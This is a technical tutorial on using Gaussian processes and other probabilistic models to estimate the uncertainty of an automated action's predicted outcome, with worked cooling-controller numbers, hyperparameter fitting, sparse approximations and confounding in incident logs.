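# Estimating the uncertainty of an action's predicted outcome with Gaussian processes and other probabilistic models

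## What is predicted, and what a gate does with the prediction

Automated systems adjust the cooling of data centres, repair failing software and respond to attacks on computer networks, and many do so without a person approving each step. One precaution is to have a statistical model predict the outcome of a proposed action and estimate how far that prediction may be wrong. A rule then uses the prediction and the estimate to determine whether the action goes ahead. Several kinds of model can do this. A Gaussian process treats the unknown relation between actions and outcomes as a random function, and gives a range of likely outcomes for any action, including untried ones. An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. Where their predictions differ, the data probably do not determine the answer.

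*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces how the use of uncertainty estimates has changed in language models, the programs that generate text and now also operate other software. Researchers used to attach a confidence score to a finished answer. Increasingly, they use the score while the model is still working to decide whether it should look something up, ask a person or hold back.

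### From proposal to decision

An *action* is what the system proposes to do. The *context* is the information available at that moment, such as sensor readings and the current workload. The *outcome* is the measured consequence that matters for the decision. An *outcome model* takes the context and the action and predicts the outcome, and it does so in the form of a *predictive distribution*, which gives a probability to each possible outcome of that one action. The *gate* is the rule that turns this distribution into a decision. The whole sequence runs:

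context and proposed action → outcome model → predictive distribution → gate → act, ask, wait or refuse

For example, a controller that cools a computer processor with a fan might propose cutting the fan's power by *x* steps to save electricity. The outcome, *y*, is the peak temperature that the processor reaches afterwards, and the limit is 75 °C. The saving can be substantial because fan power rises steeply with speed. *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) models fan power as proportional to the cube of speed, so a fan at 80 per cent of full speed draws only about half its full power.

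Google has used the same sequence on a much larger scale. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, described software that took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software discarded actions to which it assigned low confidence, then chose the actions predicted to use the least energy while meeting the safety constraints. A local control system at the data centre checked the instructions again before carrying them out, and operators could return the plant to its ordinary rules at any time. This is the company's own account, and it does not report how often the confidence check discarded an action. Such figures remain scarce, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that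 evidence from deployment has not kept pace with the algorithms.

A gate needs more options than allowing or blocking an action. In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a system to repair faults in a test application of 41 small services, on the premise that a wrong repair often does more harm than no repair. Besides twelve repair actions, the system could pass the case to an engineer, wait for more evidence, or deliberately do nothing.

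A prediction can also be used without a gate. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two arrangements for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions in software or in a simulated household. In the first, the agent receives the prediction as advice and can disregard it. In the second, a gate checks each eligible action and returns blocked actions to the agent for revision. Prediction errors matter more in the second arrangement because the prediction can stop an action, whereas the effect of advice depends on how the agent uses it.

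### Why one predicted value is not enough

Suppose the outcome model predicts a peak of 72 °C for a certain cut, 3 °C below the limit. A controller given only this number would go ahead, but whether it should depends on how far real peaks tend to fall from such a prediction. Modellers often describe that spread with a *normal distribution*, the bell-shaped curve on which values near the mean are the most likely. The *standard deviation* measures the curve's width. About 68 per cent of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95 per cent within two. The probability that the outcome passes the limit, called the *exceedance probability*, therefore depends on the standard deviation as well as the predicted value. With a standard deviation of 1 °C, the limit is three standard deviations above the prediction and the exceedance probability is about 0.1 per cent. With a standard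 deviation of 3 °C, the limit is only one standard deviation above the prediction and the probability is about 16 per cent.

The difficulty is worst close to the limit, which is also where the savings are. Shen and colleagues point out that conventional predictive controllers rely on a single forecast of the computing load, and that a minor error in it while the controller is reducing cooling can immediately breach the service agreement. Operators respond by keeping temperatures far lower than necessary as a buffer, and so lose most of the chance to save power when electricity is expensive.

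A model's average error does not show how wrong a single prediction might be. In *Machine-Learning-Assisted Hybrid Cooling of a Raspberry Pi 5*, Ghazal, Hameed and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the processor temperature of a small single-board computer 30 seconds ahead. Its mean absolute error was 1.08 °C. A thousand predictions would have that same average if 990 of them were wrong by 1 °C and the other ten by 9 °C, and those ten could all concern the same unusual action. The model's root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight, was 1.95 °C, about 1.8 times the mean absolute error. For normally distributed errors, the ratio would be about 1.25. Some errors must therefore have been far above the average, but neither figure shows which predictions had them.

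An outcome model also has to take the action as an input, which this forecast does not do. Its input is a short history of recent measurements, without the fan setting that the controller is considering. It can therefore predict where the temperature is heading, but it cannot compare the effects of a small cut to the fan setting with those of a large one.

The gate needs the *pointwise uncertainty*, the spread of the predictive distribution for one particular action. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a medical test. A patient wants to know how reliable the result is in her own case, and the test's average reliability is less useful to her. Most of a controller's past actions were routine, so they dominate any average. Averages can also mislead when the prediction is simply "risky" or "safe". If one action in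 twenty is dangerous, a model that labels every action safe is right 95 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in practice, with models that kept fairly high accuracy while missing many of the risky cases.

### Lack of knowledge and chance

A predictive distribution can be wide for two reasons. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of knowledge, and relevant data would reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is variation in the outcome that remains however much data the model has. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the meaning of the word.

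In the cooling example, the controller may propose a larger cut than any it has made before. The prediction is then wide because the records contain nothing similar, and a few trials would narrow it. Even when the controller has made the same cut a hundred times, the peak still varies because users start heavy jobs at times the context doesn't reveal. More records of the same kind would measure this variation more precisely but not reduce it.

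A Bayesian model, such as a Gaussian process, starts with a *prior*, a distribution that expresses the model's assumptions before it has any data. Updating the prior with the data gives the *posterior*. The posterior is narrow for an action similar to many in the records, but stays close to the prior, which is usually wide, for an action unlike any of them. The uncertainty in the predicted outcome also includes random variation from one occasion to the next.

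The source of a system's uncertainty may make no difference if the system must decide at once and has no other options, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede. It matters when the system can delay, refuse or gather information, because waiting for data is pointless if the remaining spread is chance. The boundary between chance and lack of knowledge is less firm than the definitions suggest, because it depends on the chosen model, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes. For example, a model that also received the queue of waiting jobs could predict part of what had looked like chance. Researchers also dispute the split itself, and Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) list seven schools of thought with conflicting principles in *Position*.

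### An uncertain outcome and a bad one

Neither kind of uncertainty measures danger. Suppose the controller proposes to switch the fan off under full load, and the outcome model, trained on many records of hot processors, predicts a peak of 90 °C with a standard deviation of half a degree. The prediction is precise, and the processor will overheat. Another action, with a predicted peak of 50 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C, is ten times as uncertain but practically harmless, because the limit is five standard deviations away. A gate that approved actions only because their predictions were narrow would rank the first action above the second.

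Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, measured the effect of this mistake in a simulation. A robot had to cross an arena ten metres square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, planning its route with a model that predicted its movements. As a standard safety measure, such planners penalise routes on which the model is uncertain, as measured by disagreement within an ensemble. The robot collided in 26 per cent of runs without the penalty and in 34 per cent with the heaviest penalty Wang tried.

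Wang's explanation is that the ensemble's predictions disagreed where sensor readings were ambiguous or training data was sparse, whereas collisions happen near obstacles. The correlation between the two was below 0.15. The penalty drove the robot towards places where its movements were predictable, including some narrow corridors close to moving obstacles. When Wang instead penalised routes that came close to an obstacle, collisions fell to 1 per cent with the same model and planner. The evidence comes from one simulated task in a workshop preprint, and Wang restricts the claim to settings where the robot sees only part of its surroundings and failure is abrupt. A penalty on uncertainty works better where the system can observe everything and the motion is smooth.

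A similar gap appears in language models that also process images. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) observes that such a model can be uncertain between two equally safe phrasings or confident in an unsafe assumption. It compares warning signals by AUC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen unsafe case above a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's own uncertainty scored 0.61, and a detector trained to recognise unsafe continuations scored 0.89. In Wang's simulation, uncertainty scored 0.60 and a small network trained on past collisions scored 0.97.

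These results count against using spread alone as a measure of risk, but not against estimating the spread. The exceedance probability combines the spread with the predicted value and the limit, and it ranks the two cooling proposals correctly. It is close to one for switching the fan off and close to zero for the vague prediction of 50 °C. This works only because the model predicts the quantity that the limit applies to. In Wang's planner, the uncertainty was about the robot's future state, not its distance from an obstacle.

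### What the builder has to fix first

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that reasoning should start from the decision: the actions available, the unknown quantity their results depend on, and the loss from each combination of the two. People facing different decisions may then need different measures of uncertainty about the same quantity. The builder of a gate therefore has four things to settle before choosing and fitting a model.

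The first choice is which outcome to predict. Dai and colleagues give the example of restarting a database and clearing a cache, each with a 70 per cent chance of fixing a fault. On their scales from 0 to 1, the restart scores 0.70 for how widely its effects spread and 0.25 for how readily an engineer could undo it; clearing the cache scores 0.10 and 0.98. A model that predicts only whether the repair will succeed cannot distinguish between the two actions. In the cooling example, peak temperature is a better choice than average temperature because a processor can exceed 75 °C for a minute while its average stays well below that.

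The period over which the outcome is predicted also matters. Dai and colleagues counted a fault as resolved only if the measurements recovered within 60 seconds, so a repair that worked after two minutes did not qualify. If the period is too short, the prediction can miss the harm. When Ghazal and colleagues ran their small computer at full load without additional cooling, it kept its speed for about 75 seconds before slowing itself down to limit the heat. A prediction covering only the first 30 seconds would have missed the slowdown. In large plants, according to Shen and colleagues, chillers and pumps respond over minutes to hours. A longer period includes slow effects but makes the prediction less certain. For the fan, ten minutes after the cut is a reasonable period to assume.

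The limit can take more than one form. Shen and colleagues use a soft threshold, above which every degree adds a penalty, and a hard critical temperature for the hardware. The fan controller has a single value that the peak temperature must not exceed. If the builder sets that value at the temperature where damage begins, a small error in the model is enough to cause damage, but if it is much lower, the gate will block cuts that would have done no harm.

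The last thing to predict is what happens if the system does not act. *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* (Booker and Musman, 2020) treats doing nothing as an explicit option for a system that defends a small computer network. The system loses no points for doing nothing, 50 for resetting every machine, and 800 if an attacker reaches a target. On those last two figures alone, resetting is better than doing nothing if its chance of preventing a successful attack exceeds one in sixteen. Asking a person instead may not work, because attacks can move faster than anyone can answer.

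Refusing a cut in fan power usually does little harm by comparison, because the fan keeps running and uses more electricity. But keeping the current setting is safe only while the load stays steady. If a temperature sensor fails as the load rises, that setting may already be too low. Ghazal and colleagues' controller overrides the prediction and turns the fan up to maximum when a reading is invalid.

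## Fitting a Gaussian process to the outcomes of past actions

After choosing the outcome, the period and the limit, the builder still has to turn a few records of past actions into a predictive distribution for an action that may not be among them. A Gaussian process does this with two short formulas. The calculation is exact, but it depends on several settings that a small set of records may barely constrain. Near the edge of the records, those settings can affect the prediction more than the records do.

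### Origins in mining and statistics

The standard textbook is *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006). Its chapter *Regression* traces the basic theory to Wiener and Kolmogorov's work on time series in the 1940s, with a forerunner by the Danish astronomer T. N. Thiele in 1880. The method is also commonly called *kriging*, after the South African mining engineer D. G. Krige, who wanted to estimate how gold was distributed in a reef from samples taken at a few boreholes. The French mathematician Georges Matheron developed the theory in the early 1960s and gave it that name. *Gaussian Process Regression*, another textbook chapter, lists several more names for the method.

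Statisticians gradually realized that the inputs didn't have to be places on a map. O'Hagan presented the general theory in 1978, and in 1989 Sacks and colleagues applied it to computer simulations, including one of a circuit whose inputs were six transistor widths. Williams and Rasmussen introduced the theory to machine learning in 1996. The calculation treats a trial of a fan setting like a borehole, because each gives a measurement at one point, and nearby points probably have similar values.

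### Mean function, kernel and noise

The model treats each measured outcome as y = f(x) + ε. In the cooling example, f(x) is the underlying peak temperature for a cut of x steps, and any uncertainty about f(x) that remains given the records is epistemic. The aleatoric part is ε, called the *noise*, which has a standard deviation of σₙ.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Each value has a normal distribution, and so does any weighted sum of the values. Two things specify the process completely. The *mean function*, m(x), is the expected value of f(x) before any data. The *kernel*, k(x, x′), is the covariance between f(x) and f(x′), which is their correlation multiplied by their two standard deviations. A common choice is the *squared-exponential* kernel:

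k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The signal standard deviation, s, controls how much f is likely to differ from the mean function. The *length scale*, ℓ, controls how far apart two actions can be while the outcome of one still helps predict the outcome of the other. The correlation between the values of f at two actions is 0.61 when they are one length scale apart, 0.14 at two, and 0.01 at three.

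Functions drawn from a process with this kernel are extremely smooth, with no kinks in the curve or in any of its derivatives. Real equipment may not behave that way. A processor that slows itself down above a certain temperature, for example, could put a fairly sharp bend in the curve. The *Matérn* family of kernels allows rougher functions. With d for the distance between x and x′, a widely used member, the Matérn 5/2 kernel, is:

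k(x, x′) = s² (1 + √5 d/ℓ + 5d²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 d/ℓ)

Its functions have only two derivatives. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) describe the studies comparing the two kernels for controller tuning as ambiguous and accept either kernel as a starting point.

### From records to a prediction

Suppose there are n records. Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between every pair of recorded actions, and let **k** be the list of kernel values between the proposed action x and each recorded one. Let **r** be the list of differences between the recorded outcomes and the mean function. The posterior mean and variance of f(x) are then:

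μ(x) = m(x) + **k**ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ **r**

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ **k**

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and σₙ²I adds the noise variance to each diagonal entry of K. *Regression* gives an intuitive picture of the calculation for records without noise. Many functions are drawn from the prior, those that disagree with the records are discarded, and the remaining functions form the posterior. Because the function values and recorded outcomes are jointly normal, the formulas give the posterior mean and variance directly, without sampling.

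The predicted mean is m(x) plus a weighted sum of the differences in **r**. The weights, **k**ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹, depend on how similar each record is to the proposed action and to the other records, so ten trials of nearly the same cut do not count as ten separate pieces of evidence about a different one. The predicted variance is the prior variance, k(x, x), minus the reduction due to the records. It describes uncertainty about the underlying temperature. To predict the peak that the sensor will measure, the modeller adds σₙ² to the variance.

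If the Gaussian process's hyperparameters are fixed, the variance of its prediction depends on where the controller has taken data, not on the outcomes it recorded there. Adding another record never increases this variance, however surprising the outcome.

### The cooling controller in numbers

Suppose the builder sets the prior mean at 60 °C for every cut, the signal standard deviation at 10 °C, the length scale at one step and the noise at 1 °C. The controller has tried two cuts: a cut of one step gave a peak of 62 °C, and a cut of two steps gave 66 °C. These peaks are 2 °C and 6 °C above the prior mean.

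Take a proposed cut of three steps. The two recorded actions are one step apart, so the covariance between them is 100 × 0.607 = 60.7. The matrix K + σₙ²I therefore has 101 on its diagonal and 60.7 elsewhere. The covariances of the proposed cut with the two records are 13.5 and 60.7. Solving the equations gives a weight of −0.35 to the record at one step and 0.81 to the record at two steps, and the predicted mean is

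60 + (−0.35 × 2) + (0.81 × 6) = 64.2 °C.

Because of the negative weight, the prediction continues the trend between the records. If the one-step cut had been cooler, the rise from one step to two would have been steeper and the prediction for three steps higher.

The records remove 44.5 of the prior variance of 100 and leave 55.5, a standard deviation of 7.4 °C. With the noise included, the standard deviation is 7.5 °C. The limit of 75 °C lies 10.8 °C above the mean, or 1.44 standard deviations, so the exceedance probability is 7.5 per cent. The same steps for two other cuts give:

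| Proposed cut | Predicted mean | Standard deviation without noise | Exceedance probability, noise included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 steps | 64.4 °C | 1.9 °C | 0.00004% |
| 3 steps | 64.2 °C | 7.4 °C | 7.5% |
| 5 steps | 60.1 °C | 10.0 °C | 6.9% |

The cut of 1.5 steps lies between the two trials, and its prediction is narrow. But two records are too few to establish a probability as small as 0.00004 per cent, which comes from the assumed smoothness and the thin tails of the normal distribution. Changing only the kernel, from squared-exponential to Matérn 5/2, raises the standard deviation to 3.2 °C and the exceedance probability to about 0.08 per cent, some two thousand times higher. The cut would probably pass a gate in either case, but multiplying the probability by the cost of a destroyed processor could give very different results.

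If the two-step cut had produced 80 °C instead of 66 °C, the predicted mean for three steps would be 75.6 °C, but the standard deviation would still be 7.4 °C. An engineer would take a jump of 18 °C between neighbouring settings as a sign that the assumed curve was too smooth or the assumed noise too small. The variance formula doesn't use the observed temperatures, so the jump affects the standard deviation only if the modeller refits the model's parameters.

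### Far from the data, the prediction returns to the prior

The five-step cut has the lowest predicted temperature in the table, even though it is the action we know least about. It is three length scales from the nearest record, so the records hardly affect its prediction, and its mean has returned almost to the 60 °C that the builder assumed at the start. Its exceedance probability is even a little lower than that of the three-step cut. This makes no physical sense, because removing more cooling should not make the processor cooler.

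The wide spread gives some protection, but how much depends on the prior the builder chose. With a prior mean of 60 °C and standard deviations of 10 °C for the signal and 1 °C for the noise, every action far from the data has an exceedance probability of about 7 per cent. A gate that tolerated 10 per cent would therefore approve a cut of twenty steps. The calculation would be correct, but the approval would depend entirely on numbers the builder chose before the first trial.

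A better mean function improves the predictions. Suppose engineers expect, from the design of the heat sink, a peak of 58 °C without any cut and a rise of 4 °C per step, so that m(x) = 58 + 4x. Both records lie on this line, so the predicted means become 70 °C for three steps and 78 °C for five. The standard deviations do not change because the formula for the variance does not include the mean function. The exceedance probabilities rise to 25 and 62 per cent, and the larger cut is now the riskier one. If the builder instead estimated the slope from the same two records and treated it as known, the prediction would leave out the uncertainty in the slope. *Regression* gives formulas for a mean function with unknown coefficients, which add a term to the variance to account for this uncertainty.

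Builders can also supply the physics by using a simulator as the mean function or by forcing the fitted curve to rise with x. Few published applications do this. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 control and robotics papers on *Bayesian optimisation*, a search method that uses a model such as a Gaussian process to choose the next experiment. Only three reported a mean function other than zero or a constant. In ordinary tuning, an over-optimistic prediction usually leads to one poor trial, whose result then corrects the model. When a gate relies on the same prediction, the damage may be lasting.

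### Choosing the length scale and the other settings

When the length scale increases from one step to three, with everything else as in the original example, the predicted mean for the three-step cut rises from 64.2 to 68.1 °C because the upward trend extends further. But the standard deviation without noise falls from 7.4 to 2.4 °C, and the exceedance probability drops from 7.5 to about 0.35 per cent. For the five-step cut, the exceedance probability rises from 6.9 to about 15 per cent.

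The usual way to choose between such settings is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability density that the settings gave to the recorded outcomes, averaged over all the functions that the process allows. Its logarithm is

−½ **r**ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹**r** − ½ log |K + σₙ²I| − (n/2) log 2π.

The term with **r** measures how well the settings fit the outcomes. The determinant, |K + σₙ²I|, grows with the range of outcomes the settings allow. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible outcomes, so it gives less to each. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the balance between fit and flexibility as a form of Occam's razor, because the maximum falls on a kernel just flexible enough to fit the data.

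For the two cooling records, a length scale of one step scores −0.20 for fit and −4.39 for flexibility. A length scale of three steps fits less well, at −0.71, but is penalised less for flexibility, at −3.57. The totals differ by 0.32 in favour of three steps. Since these are natural logarithms, the recorded outcomes are e^0.32, or about 1.4, times as probable under the longer length scale. This is very weak evidence, yet the exceedance probability for the three-step cut differs by a factor of about 20 between the two length scales. If the other settings stay fixed, the marginal likelihood peaks at a length scale of about 2.6 steps, where it is still only 1.4 times as high as at one step. A program that maximised it would report an exceedance probability of about 0.6 per cent, without showing that a length scale of one step was almost as plausible.

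More data usually makes it easier to tell the candidate settings apart. In an example from *Regression*, the data came from a process with a length scale of 1 and a noise of 0.1. When the modeller fixed the length scale at 0.3 and fitted the other settings, the noise fell to 0.00005, because the curve was flexible enough to pass through nearly every point. With a length scale of 3, the noise rose to 0.89, so most of the variation was attributed to chance. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true settings than for either alternative. The same data can fit a complicated curve with little noise or a simple curve with a lot of noise, so an error in the length scale can make a lack of knowledge about the curve look like chance.

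#### Priors on the settings

When records are scarce, the modeller can put a prior on the settings and maximise the marginal likelihood multiplied by that prior, which is called *maximum a posteriori* estimation. If the modeller judged a length scale of one step twice as likely as three steps before seeing the data, that prior would outweigh the ratio of 1.4 in favour of three steps. The modeller would then keep one step, and the gate would use 7.5 per cent instead of 0.35 per cent.

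The prior therefore needs a justification, even if it is the software's default, which is still an assumption about the equipment. *Influence of Prior Distributions on Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Inference* (2025) compared length-scale priors common in existing software and found that predictive performance was highly sensitive to the choice, in simulations and on real data.

*Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2026) bases the length-scale prior on the spacing of the training points, discouraging length scales much shorter than the smallest distance between points or longer than their whole span. This prevents some absurd fits, but it can make the length scale reflect how past trials were spaced rather than how the equipment behaves. In the cooling example, the smallest distance and the span are both one step, so the prior would keep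 the length scale near one step however smoothly the temperature changes.

Hard bounds on the length scales carry a similar risk. *ALABI* (2026) shows a Gaussian process with length scales restricted to between 0.0001 and 0.01, while a search with wider bounds settled on values between about 1.6 and 3. Under the narrow bounds, the fitted curves oscillated wildly, the uncertainty bands were much wider and the mean missed the true function. Too short a length scale generally makes predictions vague, and they can still mislead because they return to the prior, as with the 60 °C for the five-step cut.

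#### Averaging over the settings

Choosing one best value for each setting, with or without a prior, discards the uncertainty about that value. *The cosmic tetrarchy* (2026), which uses Gaussian processes to reconstruct functions in cosmology, contrasts this with a full Bayesian treatment that averages predictions over many plausible settings. The resulting uncertainty includes the differences between smooth and wiggly curves as well as the spread around each.

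Suppose the only two candidate length scales, one and three steps, start out equally likely. The marginal likelihood then gives them weights of about 42 and 58 per cent. The averaged exceedance probability for the three-step cut is 0.42 × 7.5 + 0.58 × 0.35, or about 3.4 per cent, nearly ten times the figure from the better-supported length scale alone. *The cosmic tetrarchy* calls averaging more conservative because it accounts for this extra error. Averaging does widen the spread in the cooling example, but it need not raise the exceedance probability. For the five-step cut, it lowers the probability from 15 per cent at the better-supported length scale to about 12 per cent, because the shorter length scale pulls the mean back towards 60 °C.

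In practice, the program usually has to average over several settings, each with a continuous range, so it samples their values in proportion to their posterior probability. This takes more computation because the program must solve the equations again for each sample. For a few dozen records, the extra computation is a small concern compared with the risk of acting on a single length scale that the data barely support.

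#### Advice for small data sets

For controller tuning, Stenger and colleagues recommend a squared-exponential or Matérn kernel with a separate length scale for each input, constant noise, and a zero or constant mean. They rescale the inputs to between 0 and 1 and the outcomes to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then fit the settings by maximum a posteriori estimation. They warn that without a prior, the fit can contradict engineering knowledge, for example with extremely small or large noise. Repeating one action several times before the main trials gives a direct estimate of the noise. They call these recommendations an informed starting point because nobody has yet compared the options systematically on control problems.

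The advice to rescale the data and repeat an action is useful both for a gate and for a search for good settings. A constant mean is a weaker choice for a gate, as the five-step cut showed. Stenger and colleagues also report good results from pushing the fit towards longer length scales, especially when there are many inputs. In a search, a long length scale helps the program generalise from few trials. In a gate, it also narrows the predictions for untried actions, so a three-step cut, for example, may pass because of the prior.

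The marginal likelihood only compares the settings the builder tries, so one of them will score best even if they all use the wrong kernel. The builder can also compare predictions with outcomes kept out of the fit and recalibrate the predicted spread if it is too narrow. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) explain in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* that even methods that guarantee a bound on the error assume a correct kernel given in advance and do not directly cover settings fitted to the data.

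### Unequal noise and faulty readings

The basic model uses the same noise for every action, which is doubtful for the fan. A sudden heavy job may raise the peak temperature by a degree or so when there is plenty of airflow, but could raise it much more after a deep cut in airflow. If most records come from small cuts, the fitted noise will mainly describe those, and the model will understate the variation after large cuts.

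A model with *heteroscedastic* noise lets σₙ depend on the action or the context. Stenger and colleagues note that it tends to need more data because it has more to estimate. Deep cuts, where unequal noise would matter most, have the fewest records. A builder who cannot estimate the noise for deep cuts could set it high, but this would rule out some harmless ones.

A single faulty reading can also distort the predictions. Normally distributed noise makes values far from the mean extremely improbable, so the model's curve bends towards an outlier. The reading of 80 °C considered earlier might have come from a failing sensor, and it raised the prediction for the next cut by more than 11 °C. A reading that is too low would be more dangerous. If the sensor had shown 56 °C after the two-step cut, when the real peak was 66 °C, the predicted mean for three steps would have dropped to 56 °C with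 no change in the spread.

One remedy is to describe the noise with a *Student-t distribution*, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution and so gives occasional large errors a reasonable probability. The model can then treat an isolated strange value as noise when it doesn't fit the values near it. The two formulas no longer give the exact posterior, so the program has to approximate it. Stenger and colleagues point out that this distribution also has one more setting to fit. With only two records, no noise distribution can show which of them is wrong, so repeating the same cut would be more informative.

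### Several inputs

A real controller would also use the context, such as the processor load and the temperature of the incoming air. The kernel then compares whole combinations of inputs, usually with a separate length scale for each:

k(**x**, **x**′) = s² exp(−½ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ²)

A trial of a two-step cut at 30 per cent load has little effect on the prediction for the same cut at 90 per cent load, unless the length scale for load is long. If an input doesn't affect the outcome, its fitted length scale can become very long, and differences in that input then barely change the kernel's value.

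Each additional input gives two situations another way to differ. If they are one length scale apart in a single input, their correlation is 0.61. If they are one length scale apart in each of ten inputs, it is 0.007, and a record of one barely affects the prediction for the other. Adding every available sensor may therefore make nearly every proposal count as new. Leaving out an input that matters has the opposite effect. Without load as an input, for example, a cut proposed under heavy load counts as familiar if the controller has made the same cut under light load.

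With enough data, a Gaussian process can handle a fair number of inputs. *Regression* compares models that predict the torque at one joint of a robot arm from 21 inputs: the positions, velocities and accelerations of seven joints. The mean squared error, scaled so that always guessing the average scores about 1, was 0.011 for the Gaussian process, 0.075 for linear regression and 0.104 for a model based on rigid-body physics. However, the data set had 44,484 training examples, far more than a controller is likely to have for unusual actions.

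Distances are also hard to define for some inputs. For example, there is no natural distance between restarting a database and clearing a cache. Stenger and colleagues observe that Gaussian processes work best with real-valued inputs, and that random forests can handle categories without modification. For camera images and other complex sensor data, a neural network can supply the measure of similarity. *SPIRIT* (Lee, Balachandran and colleagues, 2026) did this for a flying robot arm locating pipes and valves from three-dimensional scans, using a kernel derived from the network that interpreted the scans. The uncertainty then depends on whether the network represents unfamiliar scenes as different from familiar ones.

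### Computational cost and approximations

Solving the equations that involve K + σₙ²I takes the most computation. The standard method needs about n³/6 operations for n records, so doubling the number of records takes eight times as much work. After that, computing the mean for a new action takes about n operations and the variance about n². A gate with a few hundred records can evaluate many proposals almost instantly, but a controller that stores one record every five minutes has about 105,000 after a year, and its matrix has 11 billion entries. To fit the settings, the program has to solve the equations again for every combination it tries.

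The simplest way to reduce computation is to keep only the records most similar to the proposed action, since distant records usually add little under the kernels described here. *Sparse approximations* instead summarise all the records through a smaller set of representative points. With m such points, the amount of computation is roughly proportional to nm² instead of n³. In the robot-arm example, Rasmussen and Williams used 4,096 points, which by this rule reduces computation by a factor of about a hundred.

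Some of these shortcuts damage the uncertainty estimate more than the predicted mean. The *subset of regressors*, the method in the robot-arm example, models the unknown function as a weighted sum of kernel curves centred on the chosen points. Far from those points, every curve is close to zero, so the sum is too, whatever the weights. The approximation therefore has almost no uncertainty where it has no data. If the two recorded cuts were the chosen points in the cooling example, the standard deviation for the five-step cut would be at most 0.14 °C instead of 10.0 °C. The cut's exceedance probability would be practically zero, even with the noise added.

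Other sparse methods restore the missing prior variance and avoid this failure. Before connecting an approximation to a gate, a builder can test it on an action far from every recorded action. The predicted standard deviation, excluding noise, should be close to s, the signal standard deviation.

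## Predicting actions from records of past decisions

A gate has to predict what would happen if the system took an action now. This can differ from what happened when people took the action in the past, because the circumstances that led them to choose it often affected the outcome too. For example, engineers may restart a service mainly when a fault looks minor, and minor faults are easier to fix. A model fitted to their records will then attribute to the restart some of the success that came from the faults being minor.

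### Why a restart can look better than it is

Suppose a company has logged 1,000 software incidents, half of them mild and half severe. Engineers responded to each with either a restart or a failover, which moves the work to a backup server. They restarted the service in 400 of the mild incidents but only 100 of the severe ones:

| Incidents | Fixed by restart | Fixed by failover |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 360 of 400 (90%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
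| Severe | 30 of 100 (30%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| All | 390 of 500 (78%) | 295 of 500 (59%) |

The raw success rate of a restart is 78 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 74 to 82 per cent. If an automated system restarts the service in every incident, and half of the incidents are still severe, its success rate will be the average of 90 and 30 per cent. That is 60 per cent, well outside the interval. With 50,000 restarts chosen in the same way as the original ones, the interval would narrow to 77.6 to 78.4 per cent, and the analyst would be more certain of the wrong value.

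Severity is a *confounder* here because it affects both the choice of action and the outcome. It even reverses the comparison between the two repairs, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Restarts have the better raw rate, but failover did better in both mild and severe incidents.

If the log includes severity, the analyst can correct for it by estimating the success rate separately for mild and severe incidents and averaging the two in the proportions expected in future. For the restart this gives 60 per cent, with an interval of about 55 to 65 per cent. The analyst can get the same estimate by weighting each record by the inverse of its *propensity*, the probability that the engineers would choose that action in that kind of incident. The propensity of a restart was 80 per cent in mild incidents and 20 per cent in severe ones, so each restart counts 1.25 times in a mild incident and five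 times in a severe one. This gives both kinds of incident equal weight.

### Conditions for a valid estimate

The outcome that a case would have under action a is its *potential outcome*, written Y[a]. Each case has one for every available action, but the records contain only the one for the action that someone took. Schulam and Saria (2017), in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, set out when a model of the records also predicts the potential outcomes, so that

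P(Y | A = a, X) = P(Y[a] | X),

where A is the recorded action and X is the recorded context. The outcome on record must be the potential outcome of the action on record, which fails if, say, "restart" sometimes meant restarting one service and sometimes the whole cluster. There must also be no unrecorded common cause: among cases with the same recorded context, the choice of action must tell us nothing more about the potential outcomes.

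The records also need *overlap*, meaning that every action had a real chance of being chosen in every kind of context. Without overlap, the equation may hold, but we cannot estimate its left-hand side from the data. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, add the usual assumption that an action in one case does not affect the outcome of another, which is doubtful for services that share a database.

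A model's variance can show a lack of overlap. If the engineers had never restarted a service during a severe incident, and severity was one of the model's inputs, a proposed restart in a severe incident would be far from every restart in the records, so a Gaussian process would predict its outcome with high variance.

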